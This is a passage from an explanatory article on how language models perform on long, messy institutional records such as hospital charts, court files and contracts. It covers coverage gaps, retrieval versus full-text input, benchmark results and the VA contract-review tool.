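# How AI systems fail on long, messy institutional records

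## Institutional records and how a language model reads them

An institutional record is the collection of documents that an organisation keeps on one person, case, contract or system. Examples are hospital charts, court files, contracts with their amendments and computer system logs. Many people write such a record, often over years, and most write for their immediate task. A nurse writes for the next shift, a billing clerk for the insurer and a lawyer for the next hearing. Hospitals, courts, agencies and companies now give these records to large language models, which are programs that learn from very large amounts of text and generate text in response to what they are given. The organisations ask for a summary, an answer to a question or a judgement on the whole file, and they act on the output.

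### What a record contains

Even a record that covers only a few months mixes many formats. Xiang, Bao and colleagues (2026) built the *ObGynLongBench* test from 976 real pregnancy charts at one Chinese hospital. The charts covered a median of 184 days. When a clinician had to make a decision, the chart already held, on average, 479 laboratory results, 82 vital-sign measurements, 25 clinical notes, six ultrasound reports and three medication records.

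The people who write a record also disagree about what belongs in it. *Evaluating Retrieval-Augmented Generation vs. Long-Context Input for Clinical Reasoning over EHRs* (Myers, Dligach and colleagues, 2025) compared two lists of diagnoses for the same hospital stays. Billing coders included minor details, such as a contusion or a history of smoking, while physicians writing discharge summaries left out whatever a colleague could infer, so a summary might mention a kidney transplant without stating that the patient had kidney disease. Dates are unreliable too, since the timestamp on a note is sometimes the day it was filed rather than the day it was written.

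Much of the text in a patient's chart is reused. Clinicians paste yesterday's note into today's and edit it, or start from a template. Myers and colleagues name both habits, along with regulatory pressure, as causes of "note bloat". In the coded part of the chart, billing practices cause staff to enter the same diagnosis at visit after visit. In *Context Clues*, Wornow, Bedi and colleagues (2024) studied the coded data of about three million patients and found that the average patient had 1,364 recorded events, of which only 237 were distinct. Some of the repeats are new observations, such as a diabetic patient's regular blood tests, and these are hard to tell from copies because the two can look exactly alike.

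An amendment changes or replaces an earlier document without removing it from the record. An amendment to a contract may move a payment date, while the original contract, with the old date, stays in the file. In a US lawsuit, an amended complaint normally replaces the first one, but both remain on the docket. Nothing on the older document marks it as out of date.

Other documents are held elsewhere. *Adoption and Use of LLMs at an Academic Medical Center* (Shah, Ambers and colleagues, 2026) describes ChatEHR, a system Stanford Medicine built so that staff can ask a language model about a patient's chart. More than half of the sessions drew on records from outside institutions. One pilot user recalled a lymph node biopsy that remained without a definitive diagnosis after almost 70 laboratory stains. ChatEHR found a diagnosis from outside Stanford, which helped the pathologists reach a definitive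 answer. Once the system included outside records, users began to expect scanned documents as well.

### The penicillin file

An imaginary patient shows how several of these problems meet in one chart. The chart contains three statements about penicillin.

| Year | Document | What it states | What its author knew |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | Emergency department note | Allergic to penicillin | The patient had a rash after a dose |
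| 2022 | Allergy clinic letter | Not allergic to penicillin | The result of an allergy test |
| 2024 | Pre-operative note | Allergic to penicillin | Nothing new: the author copied an old template |

The correct answer to "Is this patient allergic to penicillin?" is no. The 2022 test disproved the allergy, and nobody has observed a reaction since. The 2019 entry is a superseded fact, meaning a statement people once accepted that later evidence has replaced. A document can be newer than the information in it. The 2024 note is the newest document in the chart, but its allergy line is wrong because whoever wrote the note reused a template and carried the line over from 2019 without checking it against the test.

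A full answer would also explain that the claim was recorded in 2019, disproved in 2022, and listed again by mistake in 2024, and that the record needs correcting. If the 2024 note had described a new reaction, the answer would be different because the newest document would contain new evidence. A rule based only on dates can't get both cases right, so the reader has to work out what each author knew.

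### Tokens, context windows and the size of real files

A language model processes text as tokens, each roughly three quarters of an English word, so a 300-word clinic letter is about 400 tokens. The context window is the largest number of tokens a model can handle at once. Anthropic's *Context windows*, part of its Claude documentation, likens it to a "working memory", separate from the text the model learned from in training. Instructions, documents, search results and the model's own answer all count toward the limit.

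Context windows are now large. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* lists 1,050,000 tokens for that model, of which at most 922,000 can be input. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.1* (2026) lists one million, and Google Cloud's *Long context* gives the same figure as standard for Gemini. Anthropic's *How large is the context window on paid Claude plans?* equates 200,000 tokens with about 500 pages, so a million tokens is around 2,500 pages. Anthropic also accepts at most 600 images or PDF pages in a single request, so a long scanned file can reach that limit with most of the window unused.

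Real files vary widely in length. The pregnancy charts averaged about 31,000 tokens. Myers and colleagues selected single hospital stays of at least a week and found means between 74,000 and 108,000 tokens, depending on the sample, with one stay reaching 1.4 million. For whole charts, they cite earlier work by Patterson and colleagues, in which nearly one in five emergency patients arrived with more than 200,000 words on file, or about 270,000 tokens. At Stanford, only 35% of ChatEHR queries involved fewer than 120,000 tokens.

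Litigation files are at least as big. Dou, Mamut and Xu (2026) collected civil rights lawsuits for *GAVEL* and found that one case can contain dozens of court documents and easily exceed 100,000 tokens, sometimes a million. One 2025 case had only 14 documents but was about as long as five novels. These counts cover only public court filings, not the material the parties exchanged privately before trial.

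Most of these files therefore fit whole in a million-token window. Even when a file fits, a model's accuracy tends to fall as the input grows.

### Three kinds of task

The same chart can be easy or hard to use, depending on the question. "What did the 2022 allergy test show?" requires one fact, so the reader can stop after finding it in the clinic letter. "Is this patient allergic to penicillin?" requires scattered facts, so the reader has to find all three documents and work out how they relate. "Does any document in this chart list an allergy the patient does not have?" requires full-record review because the answer depends on everything in the record. Missing one page can make the answer wrong, and a reader who answers "no" cannot cite any single page as proof.

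It is often unclear from a question's wording whether one document can answer it or many must be checked. Shah and colleagues found that 27.6% of queries to ChatEHR were requests to review the record, and they give the example of asking whether a patient has had any recent chemotherapy. One note is enough to establish that the patient has, but to answer no, the system has to have gone through every recent document that could have mentioned a treatment.

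When a task asks for a list, the result can be described by its recall and precision. Recall is the share of all the correct items that the model lists, and precision is the share of the listed items that are correct. Suppose a chart documents ten courses of antibiotics, and a model lists eight, six of which are real. Recall is 6/10, or 60%, and precision is 6/8, or 75%. Researchers often combine the two into one score, F1, which equals 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall), or 67% here.

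Precision is much easier to check than recall. Anybody can look up the eight listed courses, but they would have to read the whole chart to find the four missing ones. Dou and colleagues compared twelve models' summaries of lawsuits with summaries by legal experts, using a 26-item checklist of case facts. The best performer, Gemini 2.5 Pro (a 2025 model), reached a precision of 66.6% and a recall of 55.3%.

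### Four ways to give a model the record

The simplest method is to put the whole text into the context window, usually in date order, so nobody has to decide in advance what matters. This method uses the most tokens per question on a long file, and it stops working when the file is too long for the window. Anthropic's developer interface then returns an error. Other software shortens the text and continues, so part of the record never reaches the model.

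Retrieval means selecting passages by search and giving the model only those. Myers and colleagues used a typical method, cutting each patient's notes into overlapping pieces of 128 tokens and using a small model to turn each piece into an embedding, a list of numbers that is similar for texts with similar meanings. They converted a query such as "What antibiotics is the patient taking?" in the same way, ranked the pieces by similarity to it, and passed the top 20, 40 or 60 to the main model, always under 8,000 tokens in total.

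The models did well on some tasks with that small sample. With 60 pieces, GPT-4o-mini, o4-mini and DeepSeek-R1 named patients' antibiotics slightly better than they did with up to 128,000 tokens of notes, and they scored between two and six points lower out of 100 when listing imaging procedures. Both tasks suit search because the relevant passages resemble the query. Search suits the penicillin file less well, because a clinic letter reporting that the patient "tolerated oral amoxicillin" might rank below the 2019 and 2024 entries, which contain the words "allergic to penicillin".

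In a third method, the model reads the record in chunks and carries a summary forward. In the version Xiang and colleagues tested, the model received one week of the chart at a time, along with its own summary of all the earlier weeks, and wrote a new summary. The record can be any length, but if the model leaves a detail out of its summary in week three, it no longer has that detail in week four, even if it matters in week twenty. Dou and colleagues tried a variant in which the model filled in a checklist as it moved through 16,000-token chunks. Recall was very high because the model saw every chunk, but wrong values entered early tended to stay in the checklist.

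The last method hands the search to an agent, a language model that can use software tools and decides which to use next. Dou and colleagues gave their agent six tools: one listed the documents in the case, one opened up to 10,000 tokens of a document, one searched for words or patterns, and three read and edited the checklist. The agent looked through the documents, recorded what it found along with the supporting passage, and chose its next step. It also decided when to stop, and the method did not require it to open every document.

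Xiang and colleagues tested all four methods on the same pregnancy charts, using multiple-choice questions about the right clinical decision. The figures are average accuracy, in per cent, for three Qwen3.5 models.

| Method | Questions resting on one fact | Questions resting on facts across the history | All questions | Tokens per question |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whole text | 61.3 | 56.4 | 59.6 | 30,951 |
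| Retrieved passages | 58.8 | 56.8 | 58.9 | 4,308 |
| Running summary | 62.4 | 51.7 | 57.9 | 61,968 |
| Agent | 63.8 | 62.1 | 64.2 | 35,786 |

Retrieval scored within a point of reading the whole text and used about a seventh of the tokens. The running summary used the most tokens and lost the most on questions whose facts lay far apart in time, as one would expect if details drop out along the way. The agent's lead was also largest on those questions. However, these were small open models, and the charts were short enough to fit in the context window several times over. The lawsuit results give the agent some support on longer files. With the same Qwen3 model, Dou and colleagues' agent scored 43.5 on the checklist, against 38.8 for the chunk-by-chunk method, and used 59% fewer tokens. GPT-4.1 scored 46.9 reading the whole text, but this is weak evidence about the method because the model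 was different. Neither comparison included the strongest models of late 2026 or tested a full-record review.

Working systems combine the methods. A ChatEHR user first picks the document types and date range to load. The software then chooses a model based on the number of tokens, and if the text is too long for that model, splits it into chunks for parallel processing.

### How widely hospitals use these tools in 2026

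Such tools are now common in American healthcare, although the broadest figures cover all kinds of AI. *U.S. Hospitals Race to Adapt as Generative AI Takes Hold* (Garewal, 2026) cites a 2026 American Medical Association survey in which 81% of physicians had adopted AI. Epic, whose software holds the charts of many US hospitals, reported that more than 75% of its health system customers were using generative AI in mid-2025. *Epic's AI Charting goes live* (TechTarget, 2026) reports that use of Epic's feature for summarising a chart before a visit tripled between November 2025 and February 2026, but Epic did not give the starting number.

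New products arrived through the second half of the year. In August, Ochsner Health in Louisiana became the first health system to go live with Ergo Visit, an Epic tool that compiles and summarises patient records for outpatient appointments (Hughes, 2026, *Epic targets outpatient visits with new AI tool*). The same month, the vendor Abridge extended an agent with chart access across more than 300 health systems (Pennic, 2026, *Abridge Scales Clinical Intelligence Agent Enterprise-Wide Across 300+ Health Systems*). By early September, ChatGPT for Healthcare could connect to Epic (Bruce, 2026, *What CIOs need to trust ChatGPT's Epic integration*). In November, Fairview Health Services chose Layer Health's software to fill in its stroke, cancer and cardiology registries from patient charts, with promised time savings of over 70% (Pennic, 2026, *Fairview Health Services Selects Layer Health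 to Automate Enterprise Clinical Registry Abstraction*).

Announcements of this sort report how many people can use a tool, but Stanford's logs record actual use of ChatEHR, which opened to about 7,000 physicians and other senior clinicians in September 2025. Shah and colleagues counted 1,075 people who had completed the training, about 100 users on a given day, and 23,000 sessions in the first three months. Those sessions used 19 billion tokens, more than 800,000 each on average. Some hospitals are moving more slowly. Memorial Health in Savannah, Georgia, has held off on 50 of Epic's AI features and plans to introduce them gradually under clinical oversight (Diaz, 2026, *Memorial Health holds off on 50 Epic AI features*).

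## When part of the record never reaches the model

Coverage is the share of a record that reaches the model. If a chart contains 100,000 tokens and the software passes 8,000 of them to the model, coverage is 8%. The rest may be missing because the software cuts the file at a fixed length, loads only recent notes, picks out a few passages by search, or has no connection to the system that holds the scanned letters. The model answers from the text it receives, and the answer often looks no different from one based on the whole file.

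Low coverage and misreading can lead to the same wrong answer. Suppose the software loads only the documents in the penicillin file from 2023 onwards. The model receives the 2024 pre-operative note and accurately repeats its statement that the patient is allergic to penicillin. If the software loads all three documents and the model still answers "allergic", it has misread them. A better model might correct the misreading, but fixing the first error requires changing the software that selects the documents, because the 2022 allergy test never reached the model. The only reliable way to tell the two errors apart is to look at the exact text the software sent.

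Coverage also limits recall. When a task asks for a list, recall is the share of correct items that reach the model multiplied by the share of those that the model reports. If a chart documents ten courses of antibiotics and only five are in the input, a model that reports all five still has a recall of 50%. Questions that need several documents are more likely to fail, since all of them have to reach the model. If each of three documents has an independent 80% chance of reaching it, the chance that all three do is 51%. Software doesn't select text at random, so the share of the text it passes on can differ widely from the share of useful facts, and 8% of a chart may contain everything a question needs or none of it.

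*Investigating LLM Capabilities on Long Context Comprehension for Medical Question Answering* (AlMannaa, Tseriotou and colleagues, 2025) directly measured how missing documents affect a model's answers. It tested four open models on 962 questions about hospital patients, which GPT-4 had written and clinicians had refined, and varied which parts of each patient's notes the models received. With all the notes in the input, the models' free-text answers scored between 68 and 76 out of 100 for correctness. With the relevant discharge summaries removed and the other notes left in, the scores fell to between 25 and 27. Neither size nor reasoning made much difference without the summaries, although the models ranged from 7 billion to 32 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) and one of the larger ones, QwQ, writes out long reasoning before it answers.

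Asking the same questions in multiple-choice form hid much of the loss. The models still chose the right option 58% to 60% of the time without the relevant summaries, and 51% to 59% of the time with no notes at all. A system can therefore get a respectable score on a multiple-choice test without ever sending the model the right document.

A stronger model can still help in one way. It may notice that a contract breaks off mid-sentence, or refers to an annex that isn't there, and reply that it can't answer.

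### The Veterans Affairs contract tool

A February 2025 executive order gave US agencies 30 days to review their contracts and grants. The Department of Veterans Affairs (VA), which runs 170 hospitals and nearly 1,200 clinics, had 76,000 contracts to review. Sahil Lavingia, a software engineer with no experience in health care or government, worked on the review for the Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE), the cost-cutting office that Elon Musk then ran. He began on 17 March and finished the first version of a contract-sorting tool on his second day. ProPublica, an American investigative newsroom, obtained the code and the contracts it flagged, and reported on them in June 2025.

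The code gave an OpenAI model the first 10,000 characters of each contract and discarded the rest. At the usual four characters to a token, that is about 2,500 tokens, or under 1,900 words, rather than the roughly 2,500 words ProPublica reports. For a 50-page contract, it would be roughly an eighth of the text. The model processed this opening twice, first to extract details such as the contract number and total value, and then to judge whether the contract was "munchable", Lavingia's word for one the department could cancel. He instructed it to spare contracts that directly supported patient care and to flag work that VA staff could do themselves.

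The opening pages of these contracts contained little more than summary information, so the model often lacked the facts it needed to follow its instructions. Its prompt included an instruction to flag contracts connected with diversity, equity and inclusion, for example, but it flagged very few for that reason. Procurement experts told ProPublica that such details are unlikely to appear in a contract's first few pages. The model was also supposed to consider whether prices were reasonable, which would have been hard even with the whole document.

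The model marked every field of one contract "not found" but still labeled it munchable. Its explanation began "Without evidence that it involves essential medical procedures" and continued on the assumption that the contract covered administrative support. The contract was for maintaining the ceiling lifts that staff use to move patients, and its text described the lifts as critical safety devices. Whether the cause was the 10,000-character cut or a bad scan, the model had no usable text to judge. A rule that stopped the program whenever the main fields came back empty would have caught this error without a better model.

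The tool flagged more than 2,000 contracts. It also valued about 1,100 contracts at $34 million each, about $37 billion in total, although some were worth as little as $35,000. Incomplete coverage was only part of the problem, because ProPublica traced some of the inflated values to outdated versions of contracts and others to irrelevant numbers the model took from the page. The correct amounts were available in USASpending, a public database.

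The instructions also caused errors. The model recognised that one contract was for internet service, but still flagged it as "multiple layers removed from direct clinical patient care". Sending the full text would probably not have prevented this.

"I'm sure mistakes were made," Lavingia told ProPublica, adding that he would never recommend running his code and following its output. Experts pointed out that OpenAI's models accepted inputs more than 50 times as long, but Lavingia said he had to use an older model that the VA already had under contract. He also said that VA staff later corrected the wrong values and that no contract ended without human review. The department's press secretary, Pete Kasperowicz, called the review a "commonsense precedent" and said that VA employees, including contracting experts and senior staff, review a contract several times before the department cancels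 it. VA officials declined to say whether they would keep using the tool.

ProPublica found that the VA had cancelled at least two dozen contracts on the list, including one to maintain a gene-sequencing device used to develop cancer treatments. The department reported nearly 600 cancellations overall. Officials may have had other reasons for cancelling, so neither figure shows how many cancellations the tool caused. ProPublica also doesn't count the verdicts that changed solely because of the 10,000-character cut. Running the same code on complete contracts and comparing the two lists would test the cut's effect directly.

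### Hospital chart summaries

Hospital software has had similar limits. *Evaluation of electronic health record-integrated artificial intelligence chart review* (Kahl, Frieden and colleagues, 2026) describes a 2024 trial of an early Epic summary tool at UC San Diego Health. The tool ran on the original GPT-4 from March 2023 and could handle 8,192 tokens, including both the notes and the summary. In one of the samples from Myers and colleagues, the record of an average hospital stay was 74,000 tokens, about nine times that limit.

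Ten physicians tried the tool on recent patient records and commented on 147 summaries. They made 71 positive remarks, 46 about missing information, 27 about token limits and other technical constraints, and only five about invented or wrong content. One physician complained that the token limit had restricted a summary to two notes. A larger context window would not have prevented every omission. Another physician pointed out that a summary left out a patient's work-up for a kidney transplant, even though it appeared in one of the notes the model had received.

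Models now accept far more text, but much of a record can still go unused. In a medRxiv preprint, Bodanki, Capone and colleagues evaluated Epic IP Insights, a newer summary tool, across a seven-hospital health system. According to a digest of the study, Yesil Science's *Hospital AI Tool Hallucinates Twelve Percent of Time* (2026), the tool produced 706 summaries for 445 patient encounters and used a mean of 5.8% of the available notes.

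Much of that is probably deliberate. Epic's *AI for Clinicians* describes Inpatient Insights, which appears to be the same product, as a tool that analyses "recent patient data". *Inpatient Provider APeX Spring Upgrade 2026* (Devin N, 2026), a staff update at the University of California, San Francisco (UCSF), lists three summaries, all drawn from the current hospital stay. One covers the patient's background and the course of the stay, another covers the main changes in the last 36 hours, and the third gives the highlights of recent notes. Other hospitals may set the tool up differently. But if Bodanki and colleagues counted years of earlier notes as available, a summary of the last 36 hours should use only a few per cent of them.

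Whether the choice is sound depends on what the reader wants from the summary. A doctor checking what happened overnight needs little besides the recent notes. But UCSF suggests the background summary for clinicians taking over a patient's care, and background can lie years back. In the penicillin file, notes from the current stay might repeat the allergy from the 2024 template, while the letter that disproved it belongs to an earlier visit. The 5.8% figure doesn't measure how often important information is left out this way, because a tool could skip many notes that mostly repeat the previous day's and lose little.

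The researchers also built an automatic detector that split each summary into single statements and checked whether each one had support. It flagged 11.79% of 40,452 statements in 671 summaries, or about seven per summary. Yesil Science calls the flagged statements "fabricated", which goes further than the evidence, because the detector can be wrong.

The researchers validated the detector on only five of the 706 summaries. It agreed with physicians on 96.95% of the 295 statements in those five and disagreed on nine. An error rate of 3% matters when the measured rate is 12%. The true rate would be near 9% if all the errors were false alarms and near 15% if all were misses, and the small sample makes the real uncertainty wider than that. Yesil Science doesn't report which parts of the chart the detector searched. If it searched only the notes, it would count a correct laboratory value from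 elsewhere in the chart as unsupported.

Running the tool again often changed the summary. Among 385 pairs of regenerated summaries, 32.7% matched word for word and 37.9% had the same meaning. Some changes may be legitimate, because new notes can arrive between runs. When none have, two clinicians could open the same chart an hour apart and read different accounts of the patient.

How much of the record reaches the model also depends on when the software runs and where the hospital stores its data. In 2026, the medical reference service epocrates reported on a ten-week Stanford pilot in which Gemini 2.5 Pro drafted patient summaries overnight for hospital physicians. The physicians found missing information in 25% of the summaries they rated and made-up content in 2%. The missing information included events that happened after the model wrote the draft, as well as laboratory and pathology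 results that the hospital keeps outside its clinical notes, and a longer context window would not have supplied either.

### Choosing what to send

The easiest way to shorten a record is to send the model only the latest notes. Myers and colleagues compared this with retrieval on the same hospital stays, using GPT-4o-mini, o4-mini and DeepSeek-R1, and gave each method up to 3,000, 5,500 or 8,000 tokens. They plotted accuracy against the number of tokens and compared the areas under the two curves. For listing imaging procedures, retrieval's area was 364% to 552% larger, depending on the model and the strictness of the scoring. Scans happen throughout a stay, so the last few notes omit many of them. For naming antibiotics, retrieval's area was 39% to 43% larger. For the main diagnoses, recent notes did better by 1% to 4% on the study's primary measure, perhaps because doctors restate the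 main diagnoses in each new note.

Akinrele, Amiri Golilarz and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLMs Reason Over Long Horizons?*, widened the comparison to five methods in October 2026. They asked 1,000 questions about 100 patient histories, which consisted of synthetic conversations derived from real hospital records. A history averaged about 35,000 tokens and 29.5 hospital admissions. One method sent the full history. The others had a budget of 7,000 tokens, about a fifth of the average history, and filled it in different ways:

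- the most recent admissions
- passages from any admission, ranked by similarity to the question
- a compressed history, made of short facts that a small model, Qwen3-4B, had extracted from each admission in advance
- a hybrid of passages and extracted facts

On questions that the record could answer, the hybrid averaged 63.1% across four models and the full history 44.8%. Most of that gap comes from Mistral 7B, which failed to produce a valid answer to 821 of the 1,000 questions when it received the full history. Every failure counted as wrong. Without Mistral, the averages are 61.8% and 57.4%. Qwen3-8B's context window holds about 32,000 tokens, which is less than most of the histories, so the software often cut the "full" history short. Only Llama 3.2 3B and GLM-4 9B could take in every history whole, so the table averages the accuracy of those two models, in per cent. The last column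 covers questions with a premise the record doesn't support, where the right response is to point that out.

| What the model received | Questions about one admission | Questions across admissions | Questions with an unsupported premise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full history | 69.8 | 49.7 | 12.6 |
| Most recent admissions | 46.5 | 35.4 | 27.5 |
| Retrieved passages | 73.5 | 47.6 | 25.2 |
| Extracted facts | 55.1 | 37.8 | 26.6 |
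| Passages and facts | 75.6 | 49.2 | 28.3 |

The hybrid scored about six points higher than the full history when the answer lay in one admission. On questions that spanned several admissions, the two scored about the same, even though the hybrid used far less text. Differences of a point or two mean little, because the LLM judge that graded the answers agreed with a second judge only 78.7% of the time. All four models are also small, with three to nine billion parameters, so the results may not hold for the strongest models of late 2026.

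Sending only recent admissions reduced accuracy the most, and the loss grew with the age of the evidence. GLM-4 scored 83.8% when the evidence was at most two admissions back, but 39.8% when it was 21 or more back, where the hybrid scored 59.6%. At about 1,200 tokens per admission, a 7,000-token budget holds roughly the last six admissions, so the model was answering the distant questions largely without their evidence. It still got four in ten right, probably because facts recur in later admissions and some answers are easy to guess, so a correct answer doesn't prove that the model had the relevant document.

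Compressing a record into extracted facts loses detail, because the facts are selected before anyone has asked a question. Qwen3-4B could keep at most ten facts per admission, and admissions averaged 56 turns of conversation. Across all four models, accuracy on medical reasoning about a single admission was 56.9% with extracted facts and 75.5% with retrieved passages. On questions about how a patient's condition progressed over time, the gap was only five points. Extracted facts seem to preserve the outline of a patient's history better than its details.

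Every method did badly on questions with an unsupported premise, and giving the model the full history did worst. Such questions are inherently hard for retrieval because, when the retrieved passages don't mention a treatment, the model can't tell whether it never happened or the search missed it. The full history removes that ambiguity in principle, but these small models gained nothing from it.

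When AlMannaa and colleagues sent only the documents they knew to be relevant, the average correctness score rose to 75.8, from 71.6 with everything. When they withheld those documents, it was 26.2. A second set of questions, with longer histories averaging 46,000 tokens, gave a similar pattern: 59.3 with everything, 62.2 with only the relevant documents and 26.9 without them. Perfect selection therefore raised scores by three or four points, while leaving out the relevant documents lowered them by more than 30. On these numbers, a search that misses the right documents for more than about one question in twelve does worse than sending everything. Retrieval would compare better for models that lose more accuracy on long inputs.

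AlMannaa and colleagues report that retrieval can beat full text with the right set-up. Theirs combines two searches, one that matches words and one that compares embeddings, and merges the rankings with a formula called reciprocal rank fusion. The formula gives each passage 1/(k + rank) from each search and adds the two. With k at 60, a common setting, a passage that ranks tenth in both searches scores 1/70 + 1/70, or 0.029, while a passage that ranks first in one and fortieth in the other scores 1/61 + 1/100, or 0.026. This favors passages that both searches find but can push down a passage that only one finds, as might happen to the clinic letter in the penicillin file. AlMannaa and colleagues also tested sending the whole note around each matching passage, which uses more tokens but restores the context.

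Giving the model the full text is safer when the file fits in the context window and the answer could be anywhere in it. Retrieval makes more sense when staff ask dozens of questions about one chart, as long as each question is narrow and its wording resembles the text. Recent notes may be enough for a shift handover. Extracted facts work best for following a condition over many years, and adding retrieved passages recovers some of the detail lost in extraction.

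None of the shortened inputs is suitable for a full-record review. When a file is larger than the model's context window, the chunk-by-chunk method that Dou and colleagues tried on lawsuits still sends the model everything, whereas a search agent may leave documents unopened. The software should also log which chunks it sent, so that a reviewer can check the coverage without inferring it from the answer.

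## Loss of accuracy as the record grows

A model may miss a plainly stated fact even when it receives the whole file. *HELM Long Context* (Mai and Attia, 2025), a Stanford comparison of models on long inputs, points out that a model can accept a long text without being good at using it. These errors become more common as records grow, but length itself is only one possible cause. The position of the fact may also matter, so a model might use a line on the first page but miss the same line on page 200. Questions about long records also tend to be harder. A patient with a 2,000-page chart is usually sicker than one with a 20-page chart, and questions about that patient tend to draw on more documents.

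In the penicillin file, adding 500 pages of unrelated nursing notes around the 2022 clinic letter would test the effect of length. Moving the letter from the start of those pages to the middle would test the effect of position. Asking which antibiotics the patient could safely take before surgery would make the task harder at any length. Cutting text helps only if length causes the errors, and rearranging documents helps only if position does. Most studies compare short records with long ones, but the patients and questions also change, so the results mix the effects of all three causes.

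### The same question with more of the chart

*ObGynLongBench*, the test on pregnancy charts that Xiang and colleagues published in September 2026, avoids part of this problem by asking each question three times. It has 1,500 four-option multiple-choice questions, each about a clinical decision on a particular date. In one version, the model receives only the facts that support the answer. In another, it receives everything the hospital recorded on the day of the decision, and in the third, the full history up to that day, about 31,000 tokens on average.

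The correct answers come from rules in textbooks and clinical guidelines. Three resident physicians checked 100 of these answers against the charts and, by majority, judged 96 correct, one wrong and three uncertain, so errors in the answer key explain little of the results below. The table gives accuracy in per cent for some of the 17 models and the average for all 17.

| Model | Evidence only | Same-day records | Full history |
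|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini-3-Flash | 79.1 | 67.1 | 68.7 |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 77.4 | 62.3 | 64.9 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 78.8 | 61.2 | 64.4 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 74.3 | 58.4 | 61.8 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 75.5 | 58.5 | 59.8 |
| MedGemma-1.5-4B | 64.0 | 48.1 | 41.3 |
| Average of all 17 | 73.0 | 56.4 | 58.5 |

Every model was less accurate with the full history than with the evidence alone, by 7.6 to 22.7 points. Gemini-3-Flash, the best of them, fell from 79.1% to 68.7%. The same-day records often lack a fact needed to answer the question. The full history supplies the missing facts, but average accuracy was only two points higher with it than with the same-day records.

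Three medical models scored lower with the full history than with one day of it, although only MedGemma's loss is clearly larger than the margin of error. Xiang and colleagues link the lower scores to context windows shorter than 256,000 tokens. Window length can't be the whole explanation, because two general models with 131,000-token windows, Gemma-4-E4B and Phi-4-mini, improved with the full history.

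The average loss of 14.5 points reflects more than the length of the record. The evidence-only version is shorter, but it also shows the model which facts matter. A model that receives a bile acid result and the week of pregnancy can guess that the question is about bile acids, while a model with the full chart has to work that out. Medical knowledge also affects accuracy. Gemini-3-Flash got 20.9% of the questions wrong when given only the evidence, about two-thirds of its 31.3% error rate on full charts, so better reading would probably remove only a minority of its errors.

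Harder questions lowered the scores further. With the full history, the 17 models averaged 61.0% on questions that rest on one fact, 58.9% on those that combine several facts from the same visit, and 54.2% on those that need facts from across the history. The order varied by model (Gemini-3-Flash scored 66.0%, 71.5% and 65.0%), but all 17 did worse on questions that span the history than on single-fact questions. Some of that difference may arise because the questions that span the history are medically harder. The study doesn't break down its evidence-only scores by question type, so they can't show how much.

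Accuracy also fell steadily from the shortest charts to the longest, as did an LLM judge's ratings of how well the models' explanations used the evidence. However, a chart gets longer as the pregnancy advances, and the decisions change too. All 17 models did worse on later questions about a patient than on the first one, by 5.4 points on average. When Xiang and colleagues compared patients' second questions with other patients' first questions from after week 30, six models' scores on the two sets differed by no more than about two points. The stage of pregnancy therefore seems to explain a good part of the drop.

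Errors cluster within patients. Among 240 patients with two questions each, Claude Haiku 4.5 answered the second question correctly 61.4% of the time after a correct first answer and 48.8% after a wrong one. The gap was nine points for Qwen3-VL-8B but under two for GPT-5.4-mini and Gemini-3-Flash. These gaps are rough, since Haiku's lower figure is based on only about 80 patients. The models answered each question separately, so an early mistake couldn't carry over, and the errors probably cluster because some charts are harder than others. A hospital that finds one wrong answer about a chart therefore has reason to distrust the next answer about it.

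The search agent recovered some of the lost accuracy, scoring about 4.5 points higher than reading the whole chart, with a margin of error of 1.6 points. The three Qwen3.5 models in that comparison averaged 75.1% when given only the evidence, so searching closed a little under a third of the accuracy gap between the evidence alone and the full text. A smaller input doesn't guarantee the same benefit, since converting the charts to page images cut the token count by almost two-thirds but accuracy fell by 6.9 points.

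The four commercial models were versions built for speed and low cost, and the others had at most about 35 billion parameters. For the open and medical models, Xiang and colleagues also switched off "thinking", in which a model writes out its reasoning before it answers, because the extra text often overflowed the context window. The strongest models of late 2026 probably lose less accuracy.

### Adding text and changing nothing else

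To isolate the effect of length, a test must keep the question and the evidence fixed while adding padding. Chroma's *Context Rot* (2025) did this with 18 models, including GPT-4.1, Claude Opus 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. Chroma makes retrieval software, so it has a commercial interest in showing that models perform badly on long inputs, but it published its code so others can repeat the tests.

Most of the experiments extend a standard test called "needle in a haystack", in which researchers hide one sentence in a long text and ask about it. Chroma hid sentences in collections of essays and research papers of eight different lengths. One question was about the best writing advice the narrator had received from a college classmate. The hidden sentences varied in how closely their wording matched the question's.

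Accuracy fell as the text grew, and it fell faster when the question's wording only loosely matched the text's. The stronger models could answer even these questions when the text was short, so the questions themselves were not too hard. This matters for institutional records because the people who write them rarely use the same words as someone who later asks about them. The clinic letter in the penicillin file is an example.

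The content of the added text also affects accuracy. Chroma wrote distractors, sentences that resemble the answer but are wrong, such as advice from a college professor instead of a classmate. One distractor lowered accuracy, four lowered it more, and the loss grew as the input got longer. Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4 tended to reply that they could find no answer, whereas GPT models more often gave a confident wrong one. Institutional records contain many natural distractors, such as the same test on other dates and the same diagnosis in other people's words.

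A further experiment used 306 questions about long chat histories. The full histories averaged 113,000 tokens and the relevant parts about 300. Every model did better when given only the relevant parts. Letting the models think before answering raised both scores but did not close the gap. In one case, Claude Sonnet 4 replied that the history did not give the dates of a gardening workshop and of planting tomatoes, although it gave both. As with the pregnancy charts, models given the short version did not have to search for the relevant parts, so the gap is not due to length alone.

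Multiple-choice questions can hide this loss, just as they hid the effect of missing documents. When AlMannaa and colleagues gave Qwen2.5 32B all of a patient's notes instead of only the relevant ones, its score for free-text answers fell from 76.0 to 67.9. Its multiple-choice score barely changed, from 90.3% with the relevant notes to 91.0% with all of them, probably because the model could tell from the options what to look for.

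### Finnish cancer records

Strong models can lose very little accuracy as real records grow. In *Automating Clinical Information Retrieval from Finnish Electronic Health Records*, Saukkoriipi, Hernandez and colleagues (2026) tested 14 open models on 1,664 questions about 183 patients in breast cancer screening or treatment. Each model received the patient's complete record and had to find specific facts, such as whether the patient had drug treatment before surgery. The researchers divided the material into four equal groups by record length, which ranged from 1,420 to 26,739 tokens.

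| Model | Shortest quarter (%) | Longest quarter (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 96.3 | 94.7 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 96.4 | 93.8 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 96.6 | 92.6 |
| R1-Distill-Llama-70B | 96.9 | 91.8 |
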